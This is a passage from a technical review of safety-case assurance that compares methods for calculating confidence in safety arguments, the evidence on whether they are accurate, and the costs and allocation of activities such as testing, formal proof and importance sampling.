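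They also separate confidence in a safety argument's description of its context, in its evidence, and in its reasoning from evidence to claim. For example, a detector might have excellent test results while the argument describes airport conditions incorrectly. For learned components, they conclude that developers need both measurements and qualitative arguments, and should keep revising the safety case after the system enters service.

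Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems with learned components. They called the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expected that, in many situations, developers would address each source of doubt until assessors judged that it no longer mattered.

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) go further and replace the numbers with three values: true, false and uncertain. They object that a probability does not show how much knowledge it is based on, and that this information is lost when assessors combine probabilities. In their method, a claim counts as true or false only if the evidence points clearly in one direction, has an uncontroversial interpretation and comes from trusted sources and methods. If the justification for a step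 of reasoning is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the supporting evidence.

One example is a learned component that looks for cracks in photographs. The developers want to claim that it performs as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Tests show that the component and the experts find cracks at similar rates in the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks on the structure itself than in photographs of it, and nobody has strong evidence either way. The developers' claim is therefore uncertain, and testing on more photographs would not change that. To settle it, they would have to compare experts' results from photographs with their results from physical inspections.

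Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases. The method draws attention to missing evidence, but it can't represent partial progress. If a new test made a doubtful claim much more likely without settling it, the claim would stay at "uncertain" and the test would appear to add nothing.

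## Whether calculated confidence has been shown to be accurate

A method for calculating confidence is accurate if about 90% of the claims it rates at 90% turn out true. To check this, researchers need safety cases whose claims later proved true or false. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve published methods for NASA and found no strong evidence that any of them was accurate.

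### Twelve methods and nine counterexamples

Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their method with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway first reproduced ten of the twelve calculations. They then altered the examples to see whether the results still made sense. They kept the original formulas and weights where they could, so that nobody could blame an odd result on misuse of the method.

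Nine methods gave implausible results. The other three did not pass the test either, because Graydon and Holloway could not reproduce a worked example for two of them, and the example for the third was unsuitable for making variants.

One counterexample concerns a method by Ayoub and colleagues, which uses Dempster–Shafer theory to score how sufficient the evidence for a claim is. The claim in the altered safety case is that the developers have dealt with all 21 listed hazards. The evidence is formal verification for 20 of the hazards, and a fault tree analysis and tests for the last.

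| Version of the safety case | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Good evidence for all, but a bad operating record | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard, with 19 others merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second version, the evidence for one hazard scores 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency. If the developers have probably failed to eliminate one hazard, the claim that they have dealt with all of them is probably false. Yet the overall score hardly falls, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighs the bad. A bad operating record lowers the score even less. Graydon and Holloway found that six of the nine methods could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way.

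The last version describes the same system and evidence as the second, but the analysts count 19 hazards as one. That change alone turns an acceptable case into an unacceptable one. The results of three methods depended heavily on how analysts happened to divide up the hazards.

Another counterexample concerns a Bayesian network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. In their example, a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The assessor is 90% confident that both are gone and 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the network gives 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%, because the network's probability table gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even when the list is incomplete.

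Two further methods failed because they left out important information. Analysts using the SERENE project's method use separate parts of a network to describe how often failures occur and how severe they are, so the method can't distinguish a system whose worst failure is its rarest from one whose worst failure is its most frequent. A method by Nair and colleagues includes a question about whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled a list of hazards. Records showing that they were incompetent would still justify a "yes", and the method could then report very high confidence in their work.

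These counterexamples use extreme inputs, and Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a method might fail on them and still be accurate in ordinary cases. The method's proposers would need data from ordinary cases to show that. Only two of the twelve methods came with any data from people who had tried or judged them.

### An experiment with students and a survey of experts

Cyra and Górski tested their method on 31 master's students, in three groups of about ten. Each group worked on a different kind of argument step. The students first judged how strongly the premises supported a conclusion. They were then given ratings for the premises and rated the conclusion on a five-point scale. They rated some conclusions twice.

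When students repeated a rating, their second answer typically differed from their first by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, depending on the kind of argument. The method's result typically differed from a student's rating by 0.66 to 1.10 steps, so the method agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with themselves.

Graydon and Holloway call these results encouraging but point out that Cyra and Górski used the same data to set the method's parameters and to test it. They also doubt that a few students and a handful of example arguments can represent safety assessment in general. A larger problem is that the experiment had no correct ratings to compare the method's results with. If the students tended to overrate weak arguments, a method that reproduced their ratings would also give those arguments ratings that were too high, yet it would still score well.

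Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts may have given the answer they thought the presenter wanted. They also had no record of the method's past results, so they could judge only whether it sounded accurate.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

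Bloomfield and Rushby answered the NASA review in their 2025 report, which introduced the formulas for diverse, partitioned, contained and cumulative subclaims. Their main defence is that assessors look for objections and decide whether each claim is true before calculating anything. In the case with 21 hazards, assessors would reject the claim with very poor evidence, and the calculation would not start until the developers had fixed the problem.

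This answer works well for evidence as poor as in the NASA example, but less well for moderate doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. Suppose assessors accept 20 claims as true, one for each hazard, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 80% in the other. The equally weighted average is 98%, but if the claims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is only 66%. Someone who reads the individual figures will notice the 80%, as Bloomfield and Rushby intend, but a manager who sees only the final figure won't.

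Bloomfield and Rushby also respond to the objection about dividing hazards. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%, but if analysts split the first into ten subclaims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. They consider this contrived, arguing that if a test campaign is split into ten parts, each part is smaller and justifies less confidence than the whole.

That is true if analysts split the evidence among the parts, but they can also split a claim and keep all the evidence for each part. A claim about one hazard can't be less probable than a claim that covers that hazard and nine others, so confidence in each part should stay the same or rise. The objection therefore holds for averages with equal weights. Weighting each subclaim by its share of the risk removes most of the problem, because ten parts of a hazard together get the same weight as the whole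 hazard.

The reply to the third objection is stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence that the listed hazards have been eliminated by confidence that the list is complete. With 90% for the first and 85% for the second, the result is 76.5%, and with 0.1% for the second it would be 0.09%. Doubt about the list now lowers the result, but 0.09% is too low as a probability that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if its hazard list is incomplete, for instance when the missing hazards are harmless. The product is better understood as a lower limit on that probability.

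Bloomfield and Rushby's method thus avoids the worst of the NASA counterexamples, but this doesn't establish that its results are accurate, because a sound formula gives wrong answers when its inputs are wrong. Suppose three independent methods support one claim and an assessor is 90% confident in each. The combined doubt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If the evidence justified only 70% confidence in each, the doubt should have been 27 in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for their method from reasoning and examples, and hope it will prove valuable in use.

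Newer methods also need testing. When a conclusion requires several separate claims to be true, Herd and colleagues use subjective logic to combine them by a form of multiplication, so one badly supported claim about a hazard would lower the result sharply. That avoids NASA's first objection, but the results still depend on analysts' estimates for each link in the argument.

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) proposes Certus, a method in which assessors express belief in words such as "very high" and software translates those words into ranges. Diemert analysed how belief spreads through large arguments and how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs, and applied the method in a case study. These are useful checks of whether a method behaves sensibly, but Diemert leaves further validation to future work.

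### What practitioners use instead

Few engineers seem to calculate confidence in real projects. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for industrial systems. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had searched for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and nine had used checklists. Only two had calculated confidence for a real system.

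Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of such calculations. Some doubted that the methods work, and others thought that a single number loses too much information or would be hard to defend. One imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident in a system and then having to prove the figure. Another feared that two assessors would choose completely different inputs. Ten of the 19 mentioned that results are hard to interpret, for example when deciding whether 0.82 is high enough to put a system into service.

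Eleven of the thirteen critics knew about the methods but had never used them on a real system. Of the two people who had used them, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why engineers avoid the calculations than of how the calculations perform. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so the proportions may differ among safety engineers in general.

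The search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt an argument, had more tangible results. One participant's organisation had already produced a safety case for each release of its product. When the team began looking for defeaters, it found about 25 new problems, around 12 of them hard to fix. This is direct evidence that the search can find flaws that earlier work missed, but it doesn't show how many remained. Participants also complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking.

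Review's popularity doesn't show that it is accurate. One participant thought that engineers relied on it too much, and nine wondered how anyone could trust the result of a confidence assessment, numerical or not. Only six had used the results to help decide whether to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system.

Diemert and colleagues compare their findings with five earlier studies of practitioners. In a 2012 survey of 52 practitioners, participants said that judging how well evidence supports a claim was important but difficult. Nine experts interviewed in 2018 also named uncertainty and confidence among their challenges. Like the newer interviews, these studies collected opinions and experiences and did not compare assessments with what happened to the systems.

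### How well people and language models estimate probabilities

Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source of figures for how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, and most of the methods rely on expert judgement instead. Experts can badly misjudge how certain they should be, as the physicists who measured the speed of light did. The student experiment also showed that one person may judge the same argument differently on two occasions.

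The one clearly positive interviewee had found that experts give more useful answers when they react to a starting estimate than when they have to invent a figure. A starting estimate may make the task easier, but it could also influence the answer.

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models in their study of safety cases for advanced general-purpose AI. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates was below 10 percentage points.

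Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The site had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the test. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters, and Barrett and colleagues report that the panel was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events occurred. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

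Good calibration doesn't by itself make estimates useful. Suppose half of a group of components meet a safety claim. An assessor who gives every component 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good components from bad ones. A second assessor gives 80% to half of them and 20% to the rest, and is right about both proportions. The Brier score captures the difference. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

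where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The first assessor scores 0.25 and the second 0.16.

The panel's members were also far from independent, since all 50 were the same model with different instructions. If its training data were misleading on some question, they could all agree on a wrong answer. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o mini, so a current panel might do better. But forecasting questions are an imperfect test for safety cases because their answers become public within months, while some safety claims may never be tested. One such claim in Barrett and colleagues' safety case is that a company would take a dangerous AI system offline within a day.

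Safety cases also need much higher confidence than 100 questions can check. In a fragment with seven components, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the main claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. If the right figure for each were 97%, confidence in the main claim would be 81%. Researchers would need about 430 independent claims, all of them true, to show at the 95% confidence level that claims rated at 99.3% are true at least that often.

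Barrett and colleagues nevertheless recommend this kind of assessment for advanced AI, because finding and weighing doubts improves a safety case even when the final number isn't credible. They knew of no standard guidelines for how AI developers should assess confidence.

### What an established metric would need

An established confidence metric would need a clearly defined claim, a scoring method that different assessors can repeat, and a record of how its scores compared with later outcomes. The field has trouble with all three.

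The National Academies report of 2025 concludes that "meaningful safety metrics are nearly impossible to develop" for a learned model itself when the system can't detect unusual cases or detect when it has left its intended conditions. A low error rate is of little use if nobody can say when it applies. The report calls for research on metrics for specific tasks, operating scenarios and aspects of performance, because general performance scores are usually not enough to evaluate safety. The rate of missed signs per 10,000 flights, at named airports and in stated weather, is closer to such a metric than average accuracy on test images.

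General-purpose AI systems make it harder to define the claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that organisations use terms inconsistently, so one team's "robustness claim" may mean something different to another team. Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and many evaluations have no agreed right answers. If two companies each report 95% confidence that their model is robust, the figures may not be comparable.

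Researchers could test repeatability without waiting for accidents. Graydon and Holloway suggest having several assessors apply a method to the same argument and comparing their results. They also suggest having different people write acceptable arguments for the same system, since a good method should give similar confidence for each. Repeatability is necessary but not sufficient because, as they point out, a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable without measuring anything.

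The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Graydon and Holloway propose checking whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents and incidents, but accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Systems with low calculated confidence may never enter service, so a record of deployed systems would contain few of them. Lee and colleagues note that with AI, an outside company may also update the underlying model without notice. A later failure may then come from a different model than the one assessors examined.

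Measuring the confidence that a single activity adds would require even more detailed records, because researchers would have to estimate the activity's likelihood ratio. Suppose they collected 50 components, of which 40 met the claim and 10 didn't, and found that 36 of the 40 and 3 of the 10 had passed a certain test. The estimated likelihood ratio would be 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. But with only 10 bad components, the 95% range for their pass rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even if the 90% pass rate for good components were exact, the ratio could be from 1.4 to 13. After a pass, an assessor who started at 50% confidence should be between 58% and 93% confident.

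Researchers would also have to find out which of the 50 components met the claim. For detectors with a target of 2 missed signs in 10,000 flights, that takes about 15,000 flights without a miss for each one, or 750,000 for all 50. Less demanding claims, such as a miss rate of 1 in 10 images, would take much less testing and could provide a first record of whether assessors' confidence is accurate. Success on those claims would not show how well the same assessors judge very rare failures.

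## What assurance activities cost and how effort is divided among them

Developers rarely have the time or money for every assurance activity that might help, so they have to weigh each one's cost against what its result could change. Several published cost figures for conventional software come from companies that sell certification services or tools, and the figures don't all count the same work.

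### Higher software levels

Hilderman estimates in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* that software at Level D costs about 15% more than medium-quality consumer or financial software. Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D, partly because developers also have to test low-level requirements. Those tests already exercise 80% to 90% or more of the branches in the code, so Hilderman expects the stricter coverage measure at Level B to add less than it seems. Hilderman calls the difference in software cost between Levels A and B "quite minor".

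These estimates come from the consulting experience of Hilderman's company, AFuzion, which sells training and advice on the standard. They are also not quite consistent. Adding 15% and then 35% makes Level C about 55% more expensive than ordinary software, yet Hilderman puts the general increase in initial engineering costs at 25% to 40%.

Productivity figures from industry experience with the previous edition, DO-178B, imply much larger differences:

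| Level | Lines of code per working day | Working days per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | 83 to 333 |
| B | 8 to 20 | 50 to 125 |
| C | 15 to 40 | 25 to 67 |
| D | 25 to 64 | 16 to 40 |

At the midpoint of each range, engineers complete about half as many lines a day at Level A as at Level B, and a sixth as many as at Level D. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in the software, since a flight control program is harder to write than a cabin system at any level. The table therefore probably overstates the cost of the extra objectives. Hilderman, however, has a commercial reason to understate that cost.

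One Level A flight control program of about 170,000 lines took 270,560 hours of work over four and a half years. That is about 5 lines per eight-hour day, within the range in the table. A standard cost model had predicted about 30% fewer hours. The team peaked at 55 people during verification, compared with 45 during coding. In a survey answered by ten European avionics organisations, the average estimate for verification and certification was 40% of a project's budget.

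Synopsys, which sells a tool for analysing code, puts the cost of DO-178 certification at $25 to $100 per line of code, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines. It says auditors' scrutiny of the most critical code can double this.

### Proof

The effort that proof requires is better documented. Klein et al. (2014) recorded it for seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification.

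| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, code, documentation and testing | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proofs for this kernel | 11.5 |
| Later proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Check that the compiled program matches the source code | 2 |

The correctness proof took about nine times as much effort as building the kernel, or five times not counting the tools, which other projects can reuse. Klein et al. calculate a cost of $362 per line for the first three rows. They expect a similar kernel to take 8 person-years with the same methods, at $127 per line. That is twice what a standard cost model predicts for developing such a kernel conventionally, with no assurance.

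*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the same project, puts the cost at just under $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools. It says a comparable unverified kernel, Pistachio, cost a half to a third as much. The $400 figure doesn't match the earlier account, in which the cost is $362 per line with the tools and would be about $220 without them. The comparison with Pistachio does seem to exclude the tools. Pistachio took about 6 person-years, and seL4 took 2.3 times as much effort without the tools, which is within the post's range, but 3.8 times as much with them.

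The effort a proof takes also depends on which proofs already exist. Proving that seL4 protects data from unauthorised changes took 7.4 person-months, because the existing correctness proof let the team work with a much simpler description of the kernel. Klein et al. estimate that proving it directly on the source code would have taken about ten times as much effort. Later changes to the code required further proof work, and small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to prove.

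Effort is divided differently in proofs about neural networks because verifiers search automatically. Under the time limits of the 2026 verification competition, one tool would take less than six hours to run all 200 vision transformer cases. Engineers would probably spend far longer finding a claim that is both provable and relevant to safety.

### Labelled data, trials and simulation

For learned components, much of the assurance effort comes from repetition. The sign detector needs about 15,000 flights without a miss to support its safety claim at the 95% confidence level. With two signs per flight and 12 images per sign, that makes 360,000 images. If five people review each label, as in the study of label errors by Northcutt and colleagues, and each review takes 10 seconds, the work takes 5,000 hours. Reviewing one image per sign would cut this to about 420 hours, but reviewers might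 miss errors in the other images.

At four flights a day, ten aircraft would need just over a year to complete the flights. Recording on airliners that are flying anyway would cost far less than hiring aircraft. Physical trials are much more expensive when failures are rarer. A fleet of 100 automated cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles required to show that they match the death rate of human drivers.

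Most of the cost of simulation comes at the start, when developers build the simulator and collect real data to check it against. Each further run costs little. This helps most when developers retrain a component often, because with enough computers they can repeat a million simulated flights overnight, whereas each new round of physical trials costs about as much as the last. But if the simulator makes glare look too mild, all of the simulated flights will share that error.

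### Ways to divide effort

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that US defence programmes write a plan listing their assurance activities, schedules and resources. It leaves the choice of methods to developers and has no rule for dividing effort among those methods. The table compares several possible rules.

| Approach | What developers need to know | Decision rule | Main weakness |
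|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task table | The component's level | Do every task listed for that level | Results don't change the list |
| Priority by hazard | The severity and likelihood of each hazard | Start where effort removes the most risk | Hazards that nobody listed get no effort |
| Importance sampling | How often each condition occurs and which are dangerous | Test dangerous conditions more often, then reweight the results | Too few tests of dangers that looked harmless |
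| Diverse fault-finding | How often each method misses each kind of fault | Choose the mix that leaves the fewest faults or failures | Miss rates may differ in the next program |
| Value of information | Present confidence, likelihood ratios and the cost of wrong decisions | Do an activity if it saves more than it costs | Someone has to put a price on harm |
| Bayesian verification planning | Probabilities and costs for every activity and repair | Choose the sequence with the highest expected value | Many guessed inputs and too many plans to compare |

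Fixed task tables, such as the objectives of DO-178C, are easy to audit, and suppliers can see in advance what a level will involve. But developers must complete the remaining tasks even if earlier results have made them pointless, and they get no credit for working on a newly discovered problem instead.

Prioritising by hazard adapts better to the particular system. Bloomfield and Rushby would require a logically sound argument for every item, but accept weaker evidence and less rigour for items that pose less risk. Choosing the work that removes the most risk per unit of cost can still miss a target. In the earlier example, the sign system had 0.5 failures in 10,000 flights from fog and 2.5 from glare, and the target was fewer than 2 in total. Suppose it costs 1 unit to eliminate the fog errors and 4 units to halve the glare errors. Eliminating the fog errors removes more risk per unit,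 0.5 compared with about 0.3, but leaves 2.5 failures in 10,000 flights, whereas halving the glare errors leaves 1.75 and meets the target.

### Testing rare dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling lets testers choose difficult conditions deliberately without overstating the failure rate. They draw test x with probability q(x), although it occurs in use with probability p(x), and correct for this by counting each failure with a weight:

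estimated failure probability = average of [1 if the component fails on x, otherwise 0] × p(x) / q(x)

Take the sign detector at an airport where 3% of flights are in fog. With the same invented miss rates as before, the detector misses 3.2 signs in 10,000 flights, nearly all of them in fog. The error of the estimate is smallest if testers choose each condition in proportion to its share of flights multiplied by the square root of its miss rate:

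| Conditions | Share of real flights | Miss rate | Share of tests | Weight of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88% | 1 in 100,000 | 42% | 2.1 |
| Rain | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 13% | 0.7 |
| Fog | 3% | 1 in 100 | 45% | 0.07 |

To estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 20%, testers would need about 79,000 flights if they sampled conditions in their real proportions, but only about 11,000 with these shares. Clear weather still gets 42% of the tests because it is so common that even a tiny miss rate there noticeably affects the overall failure rate.

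If all the fog misses occur in the densest tenth of fog, and testers know this, the saving doubles to about fifteenfold. But to get it, they must stop testing in lighter fog, so they won't notice if misses also occur there.

The danger is greater for conditions that testers believe are harmless. Suppose 5% of real flights have the sun low behind the sign, and the detector misses 1 in 100 of these signs. This adds 5 misses per 10,000 flights. If testers expect no trouble and give the condition only 0.1% of their 11,000 tests, they will fly it 11 times and have a 90% chance of seeing no miss. If they tested in the real proportions, they would fly it 550 times and almost certainly find the problem. Testers can limit the danger by drawing a fifth of all tests from the operational profile, so that no failure can have a weight above 5.

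Testers don't know the miss rates in advance, so they may start with a small batch and then shift tests towards the conditions where the system fails. This adaptive approach needs the same safeguard, because a small batch can easily contain no failures in a dangerous condition. The simple formula for failure-free trials also doesn't suit adaptive testing well, because it assumes that tests come from the operational profile.

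### Mixing ways of finding faults

Developers who want to remove faults, and not only estimate a failure rate, have to choose between doing more of one activity and adding a different one. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give each fault i two numbers: a(i), the chance that method A misses it, and b(i), the chance that method B does. The average share of faults left is then:

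after A twice: average of a(i)²

after A and B: average of a(i) × b(i)

Using method A twice always leaves at least as large a share of the faults as the square of its average miss rate, because a fault that A missed the first time is probably hard for A to find. Using methods A and B together can leave a smaller share than the product of their average miss rates if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other.

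Littlewood and colleagues estimated these numbers from an experiment with computer science students, who learned either to check code or to test programs. Each student examined two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight faults taken from those contractors had made. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

| Methods used | Faults left | Faults left if attempts were independent |
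|---|---|---|
| Checking once | 42.6% | |
| Testing once | 48.3% | |
| Checking twice | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Testing twice | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| Checking and testing | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Testing missed more faults than checking on average, but a check and a test together left fewer faults than two checks because the two methods tended to miss different ones. For example, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 78% of checkers and 19% of testers missed another. Nobody in the experiment applied two methods to the same program, so the last three rows are calculated from single attempts.

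The model also gives a rule for dividing effort when the individual figures are unknown. If developers would be equally happy with two units of checking or two units of testing, they should do one of each. With more than two methods, they should spread the effort as evenly as possible. The rule requires developers to be indifferent between repeating one method and repeating another, which is difficult to judge. An hour of code review and an hour of testing may cost the same but differ in effectiveness.

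The best mix also depends on which faults a program contains. Four of the sixteen faults involved labels for train routes, and testers found these faults much more easily than checkers did. If such faults made up three quarters of the total and the miss rates stayed the same, testing twice would leave 16% of faults, testing once and checking once would leave 20%, and checking twice would leave 43%, so it would be better to put all the effort into testing than to split it. Developers of a learned component would need similar figures for its weaknesses, such as failing to detect faded signs, because a mix that suits railway code may not suit a neural network.

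### When a result is worth paying for

Decision theory values an activity by how much it improves the decisions that follow. Suppose releasing an unsafe component costs 100 and withholding a safe one costs 20. With confidence c that the component is safe, the expected losses are:

release: 100 × (1 − c)

withhold: 20 × c

These are equal when c is about 0.83, so developers should release the component above that confidence and withhold it below.

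At a confidence of 0.75 that the component is safe, withholding it has an expected loss of 15 and releasing it has an expected loss of 25. Developers can first run a test that the component passes with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. It has a 75% chance of passing, which would raise confidence to 0.9 and make release the better choice, with an expected loss of 10. If it fails, confidence drops to 0.3 and withholding is better, with an expected loss of 6. The test therefore cuts the expected loss from 15 to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, so it is worth paying up to 6 for it.

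| Confidence before | Confidence after a pass | Gain from a pass | Best decision without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Withhold | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | Withhold | 6 |
| 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.10 | Either | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | Release | 5.2 |
| 0.98 | 0.993 | 0.013 | Release | 0 |

When confidence starts at 0.98, a pass raises it to about 0.993 and a failure lowers it to 0.875. Developers should release the component either way, so the test has no value to them. It also has no value at 0.50, where they should withhold the component either way. But a pass adds more confidence at 0.50 than in any other row, so ranking activities by confidence gain per unit of cost would put a useless test first.

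Judging activities one at a time can also mislead. If confidence starts at 0.50, two such tests with independent errors would be worth 3.6 together, because passing both raises confidence to 0.9. Developers need the second test only if the component passes the first, so they run 1.6 tests on average. The pair is therefore worthwhile if each test costs less than 2.25, even though neither test is worth anything alone.

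The cost of a wrong decision affects which tests matter. If releasing an unsafe component cost 10,000, developers would need a confidence of 0.998 in a component before releasing it, and this test could affect the decision only if their confidence was already between about 0.994 and 0.9997. More severe harm justifies much more evidence, but only if all the activities together can bring confidence close to the new threshold. The calculation also requires someone to price deaths and delays in the same unit, which many safety engineers and regulators would refuse to do.

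### How uncertainty and overlap change the ranking

The test's value of 6 depends on the 30% chance that an unsafe component passes. If that chance is b, the test is worth 13.5 − 25b at a confidence of 0.75, and nothing once b exceeds 54%. In the previous section's invented record, 3 of 10 bad components passed, and the 95% range for b ran from 7% to 65%, so the test could be worth anything from nothing to almost 12.

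If a rival test costs the same and passes safe components just as often, but long experience shows that it passes 40% of unsafe ones, it is worth 3.5. For developers who want the lowest average loss, the test with the poorly known rate is the better choice as long as their average estimate of b, the share of unsafe components it passes, is below 40%. Developers who need an assured benefit may prefer the rival. Those who will use the test on many components may benefit from measuring b more accurately first.

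Overlap can reverse a ranking as well. Suppose confidence reached 0.75 because the component had already passed one test, and developers are choosing the next:

| Next test | Chance of passing if safe | Chance of passing if unsafe | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strength, independent errors | 0.90 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Weaker test, independent errors | 0.90 | 0.40 | 3.5 |
| Same strength, 20% chance of repeating the first result | 0.92 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
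| Same strength, 50% chance of repeating the first result | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 |

A one in five chance of repetition is enough to put the stronger test behind the weaker one.

The label audit from the earlier Bayesian network adds no confidence in the detector when it is the only evidence, so a list that ranked activities by what each achieves alone would put it last. It is much more useful after two passed tests, when confidence is 0.79 and developers should withhold the detector, at an expected loss of 15.8. An audit at that point would cut the expected loss by about 11.4, to 4.4, because it has a 65% chance of finding the labels complete, which would justify release. A third test with the same labels would cut the expected loss by only about 0.5.

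### Planning a whole sequence

Bayesian verification planning extends this calculation to a series of activities. Xu, Salado and Deng (2021), in *A Parallel Tempering Approach for Efficient Exploration of the Verification Tradespace*, use a Bayesian network to link a system's properties to the activities that provide evidence about them. A plan's value is the revenue from deploying the system multiplied by confidence that it works, minus the costs of activities and rework. The system earns revenue only if confidence reaches 0.95. After each result, a search program looks for the next activity that would lead to the highest expected value.

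They tried the method on a model of an optical instrument for a satellite, with invented probabilities and costs. Activities cost $250,000 to $1 million each, and a successful instrument would bring in $20 million. When an activity failed and confidence fell below a threshold, the developers had to rework the system. In a medium-sized version of the model, Xu and colleagues compared their adaptive plan with the best plan fixed in advance:

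| Confidence below which a failure leads to rework | Adaptive plan | Best fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | $7.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Rising from 0.2 to 0.95 | $10.1 million | $6.9 million |
| Falling from 0.95 to 0.2 | $12.83 million | $12.82 million |
| 0.95 throughout | $13.6 million | $13.6 million |

Adapting to results helped a lot under the first two rules but hardly at all under the others. If a failure nearly always leads to rework, developers end up in much the same position whatever the result, so they have little to adapt to.

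The program can search only a small part of the possible adaptive plans, because ten activities and five steps allow up to 5.4 × 10^25 of them, compared with 30,240 fixed plans. Under the rising threshold, it found a plan worth $10.1 million for the large version of the model but only $8.1 million for the full version. The full version includes every activity in the large one, so its best plan can't be worth less, and the search must have missed a plan worth at least $2 million more than the one it found.

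The value formula is also weak for safety work because it reduces expected revenue when confidence is lower but doesn't subtract the cost of harm caused by a faulty system. The 0.95 threshold has to account for that harm instead. A developer could add a separate cost for unsafe release, as in the example above, but would still have to estimate a probability table for every part of the network.

### The benefit of repair

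The calculations for release decisions assumed that developers could only release a component or withhold it, not change it. In practice, a failed test often reveals something they can repair, and a successful repair makes the component safer. A measure based only on confidence gain omits this benefit.

Suppose a safe release counts as a benefit of 20, an unsafe release as a loss of 100, and withholding the component as zero. These figures lead to the same decisions as before. Suppose also that after a failed test, developers can make a repair, counted as a loss of 4, that makes an unsafe component safe 90% of the time and never harms a safe one. Without the failure, they wouldn't know what to repair.

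| Confidence before the test | Value without repair | Value with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 7.9 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 1.1 |

The test at 0.98 had no value when developers could only accept or reject the component, but it is now worth running if it costs less than 1.1. This is one reason to keep testing a component that everyone expects to pass.

Student projects and work on adapting the seL4 kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects in its C code before verification of the code began in earnest. Verification then found another 144 in just under 3 person-years, or about one for every week of work. The comparison doesn't show that proof finds faults with less effort than testing, because the students were using the kernel, not testing it thoroughly. Klein et al. also report that none of the defects found during this stage involved a flawed algorithm, since an earlier stage of proof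 had already dealt with the design.

The number of faults repaired is a poor measure of the reduction in risk. Repairing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in a million uses lowers the failure probability by 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the reduction from repairing one fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses. Littlewood and colleagues therefore include a second version of their model that weights each fault by how often it causes failures. A method that finds many faults that rarely cause failures can rank first in the unweighted version and last in the weighted one.

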